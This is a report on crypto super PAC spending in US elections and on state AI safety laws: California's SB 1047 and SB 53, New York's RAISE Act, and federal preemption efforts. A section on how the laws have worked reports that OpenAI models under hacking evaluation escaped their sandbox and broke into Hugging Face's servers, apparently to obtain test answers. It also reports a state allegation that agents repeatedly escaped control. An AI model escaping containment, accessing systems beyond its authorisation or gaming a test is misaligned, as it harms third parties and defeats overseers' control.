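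Fairshake lost at least one donor by supporting both parties. The investor Ron Conway, who knew that Democrats needed Brown's seat to keep the Senate, emailed other backers, "How short sighted and stupid can you possibly be." Partway through the campaign, CoinGape's *Fairshake Leads Crypto PACs in $800K Daily Push Against Anti-Crypto Sherrod Brown* (2024) reported that the network had spent $54.6 million for Republicans and $33.7 million for Democrats. If the first figure includes all the money for Moreno, Democrats got more than twice as much as Republicans in the other races. Supporting both parties made sense because the industry's bills would need 60 votes in the Senate and neither party was likely to hold 60 seats.

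### What Congress did next

The industry mainly wanted two laws. One would cover stablecoins, digital assets that the issuer must redeem for a fixed value, usually a dollar. The other, a much larger "market-structure" law, would settle which agency regulates all other digital assets.

The stablecoin bill, the GENIUS Act, nearly failed. In May 2025 the Senate voted 48–49 on whether to take it up, short of the 60 votes needed. Roll Call's *Senate stablecoin bill trips on cloture vote* (2025) reports that Democrats found the revised text inadequate and objected that it did not address the Trump family's own stablecoins. Gallego, who had supported the bill in committee, came out against it before the vote. Less than two weeks later the Senate agreed to take it up, 66–32, according to Congress Docket's *Motion to Invoke Cloture on the Motion to Proceed to S. 1582* (2025). The Senate passed it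 68–30 in June, according to the Senate Periodical Press Gallery. Republicans held only 53 seats, so at least 15 of the votes in favor came from outside the party. The law allows only licensed, regulated issuers to offer stablecoins in the United States.

The market-structure bill, the Clarity Act, has done worse. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) explains that it would divide oversight between the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the much smaller Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which would get most of the authority. Critics see this as a way to escape serious supervision, which the industry denies. The House passed a version in July 2025. The Senate Banking Committee approved the bill 15–9 in May 2026, with Gallego one of two Democrats in favor, according to Brave New Coin's *Senate Banking Committee Advances CLARITY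 Act in 15-9 Vote*.

On September 15, 2026, a motion to take up the bill failed 49–50 in the full Senate (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Votes 119th Congress*, 2026). One Republican, Thom Tillis, voted no only so that his party could bring the bill back, and the majority leader was absent. Even with both of them in favor, the motion would have been nine votes short of the 60 it needed. No Democrat voted for it, including Gallego and Slotkin, whose campaigns had each benefited from $10 million of crypto spending less than two years earlier.

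The Senate had not voted on the CLARITY Act again by December 1, and the bill will die on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it first. Daodu (2026) thinks it is unlikely to pass by then and expects Democrats, who will control both chambers in the new Congress, to write their own version (*Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*).

*The Big Crypto Whiff* (Davis-Diver, 2026) puts the industry's spending on the 2026 elections at $206 million by the September vote, far more than in 2024. Everyone knew about the threat to repeat what happened in Ohio, but even Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat facing a difficult re-election, voted against the bill. Three Republicans also opposed it on its merits because they worried about community bank lending.

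The banks were an organized opponent with their own money and lobbyists. Ostroff and Sommerfield (2026), in *Senate Adjourns Without Clarity Act Vote*, report that the American Bankers Association and others wanted senators to use the bill to close a loophole that let crypto companies pay interest on stablecoins, which could draw deposits away from banks. Still, The Contrarian's *CLARITY Act Fails in the Senate* (2026) treats Trump's personal profits from crypto as the main obstacle. That can't be the whole explanation, because Democrats had raised the same objection to the GENIUS Act and many still voted for it.

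### How much of this the money explains

Much of the industry's success after 2024 came from President Trump. Under Joe Biden, the SEC policed crypto aggressively. Trump put Paul Atkins, a former adviser to the industry, in charge of the agency, and NPR describes its approach as radically different. These changes did not require a new law. The industry had courted Trump before the election, so his support was not wholly independent of its political effort, but its spending on Senate races in Michigan and Arizona did not produce that support.

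Brown's defeat is also weak evidence of the ads' power. Trump carried Ohio by about 11 points in 2024 while Moreno beat Brown by less than 4, so Brown lost despite doing much better than his party's presidential candidate. Moreno won by about 206,000 votes, so to decide the race, the crypto ads would have had to move some 103,000 people from Brown to Moreno, at about $390 each. That is possible in a contest of more than 5 million voters, but both sides were already advertising heavily, which usually reduces the effect of another ad. *8 Questions I'm Watching Right Now* (crypto research regulation lab, 2026) counted more than $24 million of new crypto spending against Brown before he returned to the Senate in 2026. His return also suggests that the national mood mattered more than the ads.

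In California, Porter finished third, about 16 points behind second place, in a primary that sent two candidates to the general election. An attack that lowered her vote share by a few points would not have changed the result.

Fairshake may have had help from the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC. Semafor's *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?* found that AIPAC also spent money in all 29 races that the main Fairshake committee entered. Fairshake spent about $40.7 million in those races and AIPAC spent $32.1 million. Fairshake says it chose candidates for their positions on digital assets, but some people in the industry privately wondered whether it was following AIPAC to build a reputation for winning. In one of these races, the primary in which Representative Jamaal Bowman of New York lost his seat, Fairshake spent $2 million against him and AIPAC's super PAC spent several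 times as much.

Finally, Congress was not hostile to crypto before the money arrived. Fortune (2024) reports that members of both parties worked together on crypto bills in 2020 and 2022, until the collapse of the exchange FTX stalled their efforts. In May 2024, before most of Fairshake's spending, the House passed an earlier market-structure bill with 71 Democratic votes. After the election, the Clarity Act got 78. The comparison is rough because the bills and the members were not identical, but it suggests that support in the House did not change much. However, by May 2024 Fairshake and its affiliates had already raised over $100 million and claimed credit for beating Porter, which may have influenced some of the 71 Democrats.

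The strongest evidence for Fairshake's influence is therefore the Senate's passage of the GENIUS Act, which required Democratic votes. After the first vote failed, some Democrats may have negotiated instead of letting the bill die because they feared being targeted and defeated like Brown. But the bill was narrow and had bipartisan sponsors and the president's support, so it might well have passed without the spending.

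### Votes, access and laws

Campaign money could buy voters' support for a candidate, officials' time, or the content of laws. The evidence is good for the first two and much weaker for the third.

Advertising does change votes, though usually not many. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw 2022) covers elections from 2000 to 2018 for offices from president down to state treasurer. Because campaigns advertise most where they expect a close race, the study tracks how a county's vote changed as the balance of ads shifted from one election to the next. It also compares neighboring counties in different television markets, whose residents see different ads but are otherwise similar. Ads had much larger effects in lower-level races than in presidential ones, and they worked mainly by persuading people rather than by getting a party's supporters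 to turn out.

This pattern favors a super PAC that spends on congressional races. Voters know less about a House candidate than about a presidential nominee, so they learn more from an ad. Primaries should favor the super PAC even more, since voters cannot use party labels to choose between candidates of the same party, but the study did not test primaries.

The evidence on access comes mainly from the field experiment mentioned earlier, reported in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman 2016). CREDO Action, a liberal organization, sought meetings with 191 House offices to win support for a bill to ban a chemical. All the offices belonged to one party, and none was already sponsoring the bill. In each district, about a dozen CREDO members who had donated to campaigns agreed to attend. The researchers sorted the offices into groups of three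 similar legislators and randomly chose which offices to tell that the visitors were donors. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when their offices were told.

According to a press account quoted by Election Law Blog, 2.4% of offices offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff to people described only as constituents, and 12.5% offered one to donors. That amounts to 3 of 127 offices and 8 of 64. Random assignment makes the direction of the effect credible, but with counts this small its exact size is uncertain. Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that offices may have taken the mention of donations as a sign that the group cared more about its bill.

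The invitations did not say that the visitors had donated to the legislator they were asking to meet. A legislator may meet someone else's donor hoping for a future donation, or to discourage a donation to an opponent. The same reasoning applies to a super PAC that has not yet spent money in a legislator's state. Kalla and Broockman suggest that very large donors probably get even better access than the ordinary donors in their experiment, which is plausible but untested.

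In a later experiment, *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent public-records requests to city governments in five states and did not find that donors got better treatment. But cities are legally required to answer records requests, and answering one takes none of a politician's time. Meetings with members of Congress are scarce, and members can freely refuse them, so a donation can make more difference.

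Most studies have found that contributions have little effect on laws. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why Is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, took up a long-standing question: if contributions buy policy, why don't companies spend far more? The federal government was then spending nearly $2 trillion a year, while the 2000 elections had cost only about $3 billion. They reviewed some 40 studies of contributions and votes in Congress. In about three-quarters of the cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect or were associated with votes against the donor's interest. In their own analysis of legislators' records, the apparent effect of contributions largely disappeared after they accounted for each legislator's party, district and lasting views. They concluded that most people donate for much the same reasons that they take part in politics in other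 ways, not as an investment.

Kalla and Broockman explain why such studies can err in either direction. Donors tend to support politicians who already agree with them, which makes money look more powerful than it is. If donors focus on doubtful legislators, those legislators will still vote against them fairly often, and the money will look useless even when it works. Studies of money spent also miss the effect of threats to spend it, like those in Chamon and Kaplan's model. Kalla and Broockman compare this to judging whether guns help robbers by counting only the robberies in which someone fires.

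The 2003 review is also limited to legally capped contributions, mostly of a few thousand dollars each, from before the era of super PACs. It doesn't show whether a credible threat to spend $40 million against one senator works.

Gallego's record is consistent with money helping most early in the legislative process. He supported both crypto bills in committee and opposed each in its first floor vote. *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices* argues that access has little value in itself but lets groups influence the drafting and committee stages, where few people are watching. But Gallego may have liked the bills and disliked only particular versions of them, and Fairshake may have backed him because he liked them.

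### Why obscurity helps, and what that predicts for AI

A legislator deciding whether to defy an industry has to compare the votes its ads would take away with the votes the issue would bring. The earlier formula for the testing rule extends to this choice. If *s* is the share of voters in favor, and *p* and *q* are the fractions of supporters and opponents who vote on the rule, then among *N* voters, endorsing it moves *N* × [*s* × *p* − (1 − *s*) × *q*] / 2 votes to the candidate, who would have had the other half anyway. If the industry's ads would move more votes than that to the opponent, endorsing the rule loses votes overall.

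Suppose 70% of 100,000 voters support the rule, but only 0.5% of people on each side base their vote on it. Endorsing the rule then gains a candidate 100 votes, which a small ad campaign can outweigh. If 10% on each side base their vote on it, endorsing it gains 2,000 votes, and the ads must be 20 times as effective to outweigh that. Public support is the same in both cases, but the rule is more salient in the second.

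Obscurity also protects the ads from backlash. Fairshake could praise a candidate's views on the border because few viewers would ask why a crypto group cared about it. If the sponsor's issue angers voters, an opponent can tell them who paid for the ads, and the money may then hurt the candidate it was meant to help. Obscure issues also attract fewer organized rivals, although the banks' campaign shows that a rival industry alone can cause trouble even when the public isn't paying attention.

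Piper (2026) argues in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that the method fails for AI because Americans increasingly care about AI, while most never paid attention to crypto. That is probably right about AI as a whole, but AI covers many issues. Someone who votes against a data center because of electricity bills may have no opinion on how much computing power should bring a model under a safety law.

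The crypto case therefore predicts that industry money will influence some parts of AI policy more than others. It should do worst on data centers and jobs, where voters have strong feelings. It should do better on technical questions such as which developers a law covers, how soon they must report an accident and which state laws a federal bill would displace. It should have more influence in committee rooms and private negotiations than in floor votes that make the news. It should have less where AI companies disagree, since Anthropic's support for regulation gives legislators another source of expertise and some hope of financial help. If the accelerationists' donors lose even on the obscure provisions, then crypto's success owed less to obscurity than it appears to, and more to a friendly president and a favorable election year.

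## California's vetoed AI safety bill and the laws that followed it

If the crypto campaign is a guide, the AI industry should prevail most often on technical provisions that few voters follow. Three state bills consist almost entirely of such provisions. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers responsible for keeping their largest models from causing a catastrophe, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same senator. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act that year, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53.

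### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat who has since won a seat in Congress, wrote SB 1047 with the backing of the advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing power. A company that adapted another developer's covered model took on the same duties as that developer only if it spent more than $10 million on the extra training. Most start-ups and university laboratories were therefore exempt.

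The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms," which included mass casualties from a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon that a model helped someone build. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from crimes that a model committed largely on its own.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and take reasonable care to prevent one. The bill would have barred release if an unreasonable risk remained. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. Companies that rent out large computing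 clusters would have had to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

The shutdown requirement, which opponents called a "kill switch," applied only to models that developers directly control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). A developer would therefore not have had to disable copies that other people had downloaded.

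The attorney general could have sued a developer whose violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety. The fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, the maximum fine would have been $50 million for the first violation and $150 million for a later one.

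### The lobbying and the veto

Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate frontier models because their risks are national. Other critics focused on open models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). A developer cannot recall published weights, so these critics feared that liability for other people's misuse would stop companies from releasing open models. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that this would hurt academic researchers, who depend on such models.

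Eight of California's members of Congress also asked Newsom to reject the bill. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that they called the risks it was meant to address "hypothetical," while some technology executives called them science fiction.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, supported the bill, as did Elon Musk and more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies. They argued that the leading developers had already promised to do most of what it required. Anthropic at first asked for changes. After getting many of them, it told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

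Legislators made those changes in August 2024. They removed a proposed state agency for frontier models and left a smaller board. They dropped criminal penalties for lying to the state about safety, and replaced a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar legal standard of reasonable care. They also stopped the attorney general from seeking fines before a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat. Most of the companies that had opposed the bill still opposed it after these concessions.

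Legislators were much less divided than the industry. The Senate first passed the bill 32–1, according to the policy site California Compute, and the Assembly passed the amended version by about three to one. The governor could still stop the bill, because it had won fewer than the 54 Assembly votes needed to override a veto, and California's legislators had not overridden one in more than four decades.

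Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His main stated reason was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security." Michigan Public (2024) quotes his warning that "smaller, specialized models" might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill's strict rules would apply whether or not a company used its model in a risky setting and could burden California's leading companies.

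The first reason does not explain why Newsom signed SB 53 a year later, because that law also covers only the largest developers. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law's text, includes a finding that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that another law may then be needed. The concern about burdening companies fits his decisions better, since SB 53 costs them much less. He did not oppose AI regulation in general, and signed 17 other AI bills in the month he vetoed SB 1047.

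### How SB 53 took shape

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced a group of experts to advise on frontier models. Its leaders were Li, who had opposed SB 1047, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. Their final report, in June 2025, took no position on any particular bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach in which developers disclose more about their safety practices, employees who raise concerns get legal protection, outside experts evaluate models, and the state collects incident reports.

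Senator Scott Wiener had started again in January 2025 with a small bill, SB 53, that covered only whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. On July 9, three weeks after the report, he added disclosure requirements for the largest companies. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, published by his office, attributes the additions to the group's recommendations, and the law cites the report. Two of SB 1047's three sponsors, Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill.

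The July version still required outside audits, starting in 2030. Legislators removed that requirement in September 2025 and cut the highest fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation. They also narrowed two less noticed provisions. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments limited which workers the law protects. The final text mainly covers employees whose job involves assessing or managing the most serious risks, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who notices a danger may not qualify. The San Francisco Public Press found that another change required companies to report a hack only if it led to physical harm.

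The Senate approved the final text 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after the veto. Wiener later said in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that he had worked hard with the governor on a bill "that he would sign." SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. SB 1047 had no equivalent of these summaries, which matter because companies use their most capable models internally before releasing them.

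### How New York's bill became more like California's

Assemblyman Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced New York's RAISE Act in March 2025, and Bores's later run for Congress made the bill nationally known. It borrowed some of SB 1047's main terms, including "critical harm" and "safety and security protocol." An early draft required outside audits, but the sponsors removed that requirement before the legislature voted, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The version that passed in June still barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

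New York governors can sign a bill on condition that legislators later pass agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. Because the governor can veto the bill if legislators refuse, the governor can in effect rewrite it after it has passed. Hochul signed the RAISE Act on these terms in December 2025. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations" on large models "without adequate specificity." Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry.

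The amendments, which Hochul signed in March 2026, removed the ban on deploying dangerous models and cut the maximum fines by 90%. According to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), they also changed the test for who is covered from computing costs to annual revenue of more than $500 million, as in California.

New York's law is nevertheless stronger than California's in some respects. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, while California gives them 15 days in most cases. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will be able to write further rules, and companies will fund the office. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, calls some of these provisions "a marked departure" from California's. The table compares the final New York law with the two California bills.

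| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE Act (final version, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Largely as in SB 53 |
| Safety plan | Required | Required, and published | Required, and published |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | Dropped | Passed by legislators, then dropped |
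| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Dropped | Not included |
| Outside audits | Yearly | Dropped | Dropped before passage |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training computing costs, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, for fewer workers | Not included |
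| Public computing cluster | Yes | Yes, at the planning stage | Not included |
| State oversight | New board | Existing emergency services office | New office that can write rules |
| Registration and fees | Audit fees to the state only | None | Added |

### How the laws have worked so far

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and the first public accusation came within weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own safety plan required. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The accusation showed how the law is supposed to work, because when a company has to publish a plan and follow it, outsiders can compare the plan with what the company does. But only the attorney general can seek a fine, and no public case followed.

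A more serious test came in July. OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack, and had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them. The models were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the open internet. They escaped through a flaw in it and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, apparently to find the answers to the hacking test. According to Mission Local, about 700 AI agents took part. Hugging Face stopped the attack itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own models.

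OpenAI did not have to report any of this under SB 53. KQED explains that the law mainly covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. A state emergency services official told legislators in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold." At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

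It is unclear which models the law covers. Brookings wrote that no existing model had reached the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI said in February that it was complying, which suggests that it considered itself covered. But outsiders can seldom check how much compute a company used for training, and a model can become more capable without more training compute.

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the start of October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He sued the company in mid-November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. CyberScoop's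 *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. No court has ruled on these claims yet.

The complaint's first page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. So the state's most important action against a frontier developer relies mainly on powers the state would have had without Wiener's bills. No fine under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so New York has not yet been able to enforce it.

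### Did the vetoed bill produce the later laws?

There is good evidence that SB 1047 put the later laws on the agenda. Senator Scott Wiener's office notes that Newsom convened the working group after the veto, and the group's report supplied most of what Wiener then added to SB 53. RAISE reused SB 1047's vocabulary. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) says that SB 53 inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. Cuéllar, who helped lead the working group, co-wrote the paper, so it is not a disinterested source on the group's influence, but the order of events supports its account. The laws in the three states are not independent successes, since the later ones could copy the first.

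It is harder to show that SB 1047 made SB 53 look moderate. If it had, opponents should have softened, and the evidence for that is mixed. Anthropic went from a cautious letter on SB 1047 to an endorsement of SB 53, but OpenAI opposed both bills, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). SB 53 also did no better in the legislature, where SB 1047 had already won by wide margins. Newsom clearly changed position, but he may have signed SB 53 simply because it was more moderate. The United States Studies Centre reports that Wiener described SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law. A governor who disliked liability could have preferred SB 53 even if he had never seen the stricter bill.

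Without Wiener and the groups that lost the fight over SB 1047 in 2024, California would probably have passed a transparency law later, if at all. The ideas would have been available without SB 1047, since much of SB 53 was already company policy. In 2023 and 2024 the main developers had promised governments that they would test their models and publish safety plans, and Wiener's office said that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments." The European Union was also developing similar requirements for many of the same companies. The companies therefore had less reason to fight these requirements than to fight liability. But Congress had the same ideas available and passed no such law. In the states, someone had to draft a bill and keep bringing it back, and in California Wiener and those groups did so.

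The industry's influence is clearest in what the laws leave out. In both states, legislators passed a stricter version and the governor insisted on a milder one. That fits the prediction about obscure provisions, since few voters were following the definition of an incident or the size of a fine. It does not prove that lobbying changed either governor's mind, because Newsom and Hochul lead states where technology and finance are very important and may have worried about losing business even without being lobbied. Hochul also had a reason to match California, because companies could then follow similar rules in both states.

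Supporters of SB 1047 disagree about how much of it SB 53 left out. After the veto, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that SB 1047 mostly required companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. By that description, SB 53 kept the core of the bill. But after the Hugging Face attack, Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, and Nathan Calvin of Encode said that mandatory audits could have helped prevent it. A former OpenAI employee estimated that SB 1047 would have "sped up state AI policy by about two years." Representatives Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, who had signed the letter against SB 1047, said they had no regrets, and Khanna still favors federal regulation.

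Wiener is probably right about reporting. SB 1047 would have required a developer to report an incident if a model acted on its own in a way that clearly increased the risk of a critical harm, even if no one was hurt. Hundreds of agents attacking another company's servers would probably qualify. It is less clear that the bill would have prevented the attack, because a yearly audit could easily have missed a flaw in one sandbox. But an auditor would have checked whether OpenAI was following its own safety policies, and the state now says it was not. The outside researchers who investigated the attack could examine only what OpenAI allowed, and they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked. A company could not so easily impose that restriction on auditors required by law.

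### The return of the dropped provisions

The attack changed the politics within weeks. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). In September Newsom signed laws that create a state registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent organizations to assess AI systems (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). The state can more easily require outside audits once it has a way to recognize qualified auditors.

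On December 7, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would go much further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, describes it as SB 53 with "embedded evaluators and actual enforcement." The bill would have outside evaluators work within the companies, provide for emergency shutdown, and lower the computing threshold to 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 1047's. The speaker of the Assembly is a co-author, and the bill draws on recommendations from Newsom's administration. Its sponsors include Bonta and Encode, which also sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53.

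This is close to what Kingdon's framework predicts, since an accident made the problem urgent and advocates had solutions ready. The accident probably explains more of the timing than the advocates' earlier campaign does, because audits and shutdown powers got nowhere in 2025, when many of the same people were pushing for them. The earlier bills explain more of the content, because legislators could amend a law already in force, with its definitions and reporting channels, and had a list of omissions that the law's supporters had been complaining about since 2025. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign AB 1 if it passes.

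## The attempts to override state AI laws

The governors of California and New York weakened AI safety bills before signing them. Accelerationists wanted Congress to go much further and stop states from regulating AI developers at all. President Trump supported them and Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress, but by December 2026, after a year and a half of trying, the accelerationists still had not gotten such a law passed.

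### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The clause put no federal rules in their place. The law firm Goodwin (2025) wrote that it would have stopped more than 1,000 AI bills then pending in state legislatures.

Supporters put the moratorium in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority, without the 60 votes that most bills need. But the Byrd rule excludes provisions that have little to do with the budget. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reports that the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz of Texas, dealt with this by requiring states to comply with the moratorium to get funding from BEAD, a federal program that pays for broadband internet in poorly served areas.

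Opponents of the moratorium included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy, a legal blog. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed with Cruz on a compromise that would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted certain state laws. She abandoned the compromise during the last night of voting and joined Republican Susan Collins and Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey in proposing to remove the whole provision. The Senate removed it on July 1, 2025, by 99 votes to 1.

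### Who broke with whom

The important split was among Republicans. Cruz said that Trump had called the five-year compromise "a terrific agreement" the night before the vote. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and once Trump's press secretary, called the moratorium's removal "a monumental win for Republican Governors" (WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*). Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia voted for the budget bill in the House but later said she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no.

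According to Axios (2025), some Republican senators thought their own states had valuable AI laws and didn't want to put popular internet grants at risk. Tennessee, for example, had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. The Markup (2025) adds that the dissenters worried about deepfakes, jobs and the rights of state governments.

Blackburn feared that technology companies would exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives." She argued that "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens" until Congress passed its own protections for children and privacy (*Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*). In March 2026 she published her own draft bill, which would preempt conflicting state laws.

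The 99–1 vote overstates the moratorium's unpopularity in the Senate. Republicans held 53 seats, so four of them could remove the clause by voting with all 47 members of the Democratic caucus. Once the compromise had collapsed, the remaining Republicans had little reason to defend the original. The Daily Caller News Foundation reports that removing the moratorium also settled a major objection that some conservatives had to the budget bill. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was retiring, voted to keep it.

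Cruz claimed that the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out. His claim is hard to check, but his willingness to bargain with her suggests that he was only a few votes short. A handful of Republicans, under pressure from officials in their own states, probably decided the outcome.

### The defense bill and the executive order

In September 2025 Cruz published a framework for AI policy. One of its aims was to "Prevent a Patchwork of Burdensome AI Regulation," probably by preempting state laws, according to Roll Call (2025). In November Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard," and Republican lawmakers again circulated preemption language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

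This time, supporters of preemption wanted to attach a moratorium on state AI laws to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. But the defense bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans could not pass it alone. Members of Congress wrote to the leaders of both parties that they strongly opposed putting a moratorium in the bill (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025). The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, argued in *ALERT* (2025) that nothing had fundamentally changed since the 99–1 vote. Congress passed the defense bill in December with provisions on military uses of AI but without preemption.

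Trump had signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one directed federal agencies to pressure states by other means. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) describes how far each agency had got by late June. Jung works for TechFreedom, a think tank that favors a national standard.

On January 9, 2026, the Justice Department created the required task force, whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had until March 11 to list the state laws it considered "onerous." It also had to announce that states with such laws could not receive the BEAD money they had left over after building networks. By late June it had done neither. The Federal Communications Commission had instructions to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models after Commerce published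 its list, so it was still waiting.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, had to explain when federal law against deception overrides state AI laws. It also missed the March deadline. In July it voted 2–0 to seek comments on a draft. The draft would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, had made the same point about the president in December.

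The order also called for White House advisers to recommend legislation, and they published a framework in March. By then even the administration was treating the order as a stopgap until Congress acted.

### What the pressure did in the states

Colorado is the clearest case of a state weakening a law while the federal government was attacking it. Its 2024 AI Act would have required companies that develop or use AI for decisions such as hiring and lending to guard against discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later. That same day, Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement, and a court blocked it within three days. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying people when companies use AI to make decisions about them. EPIC said the new law removed "many important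 safety and testing requirements."

Jung counts this as the task force's first legal victory. The victory is modest because Colorado had agreed to the pause, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the state rewrote the law before any court had ruled on the suits. The law was also in trouble well before Trump's order. Polis expressed reservations when he signed it in 2024, and legislators postponed it in 2025 while they looked for a compromise with business. The lawsuit may have hurried them and strengthened the industry's bargaining position in the final negotiations, but Colorado would probably have weakened the law anyway.

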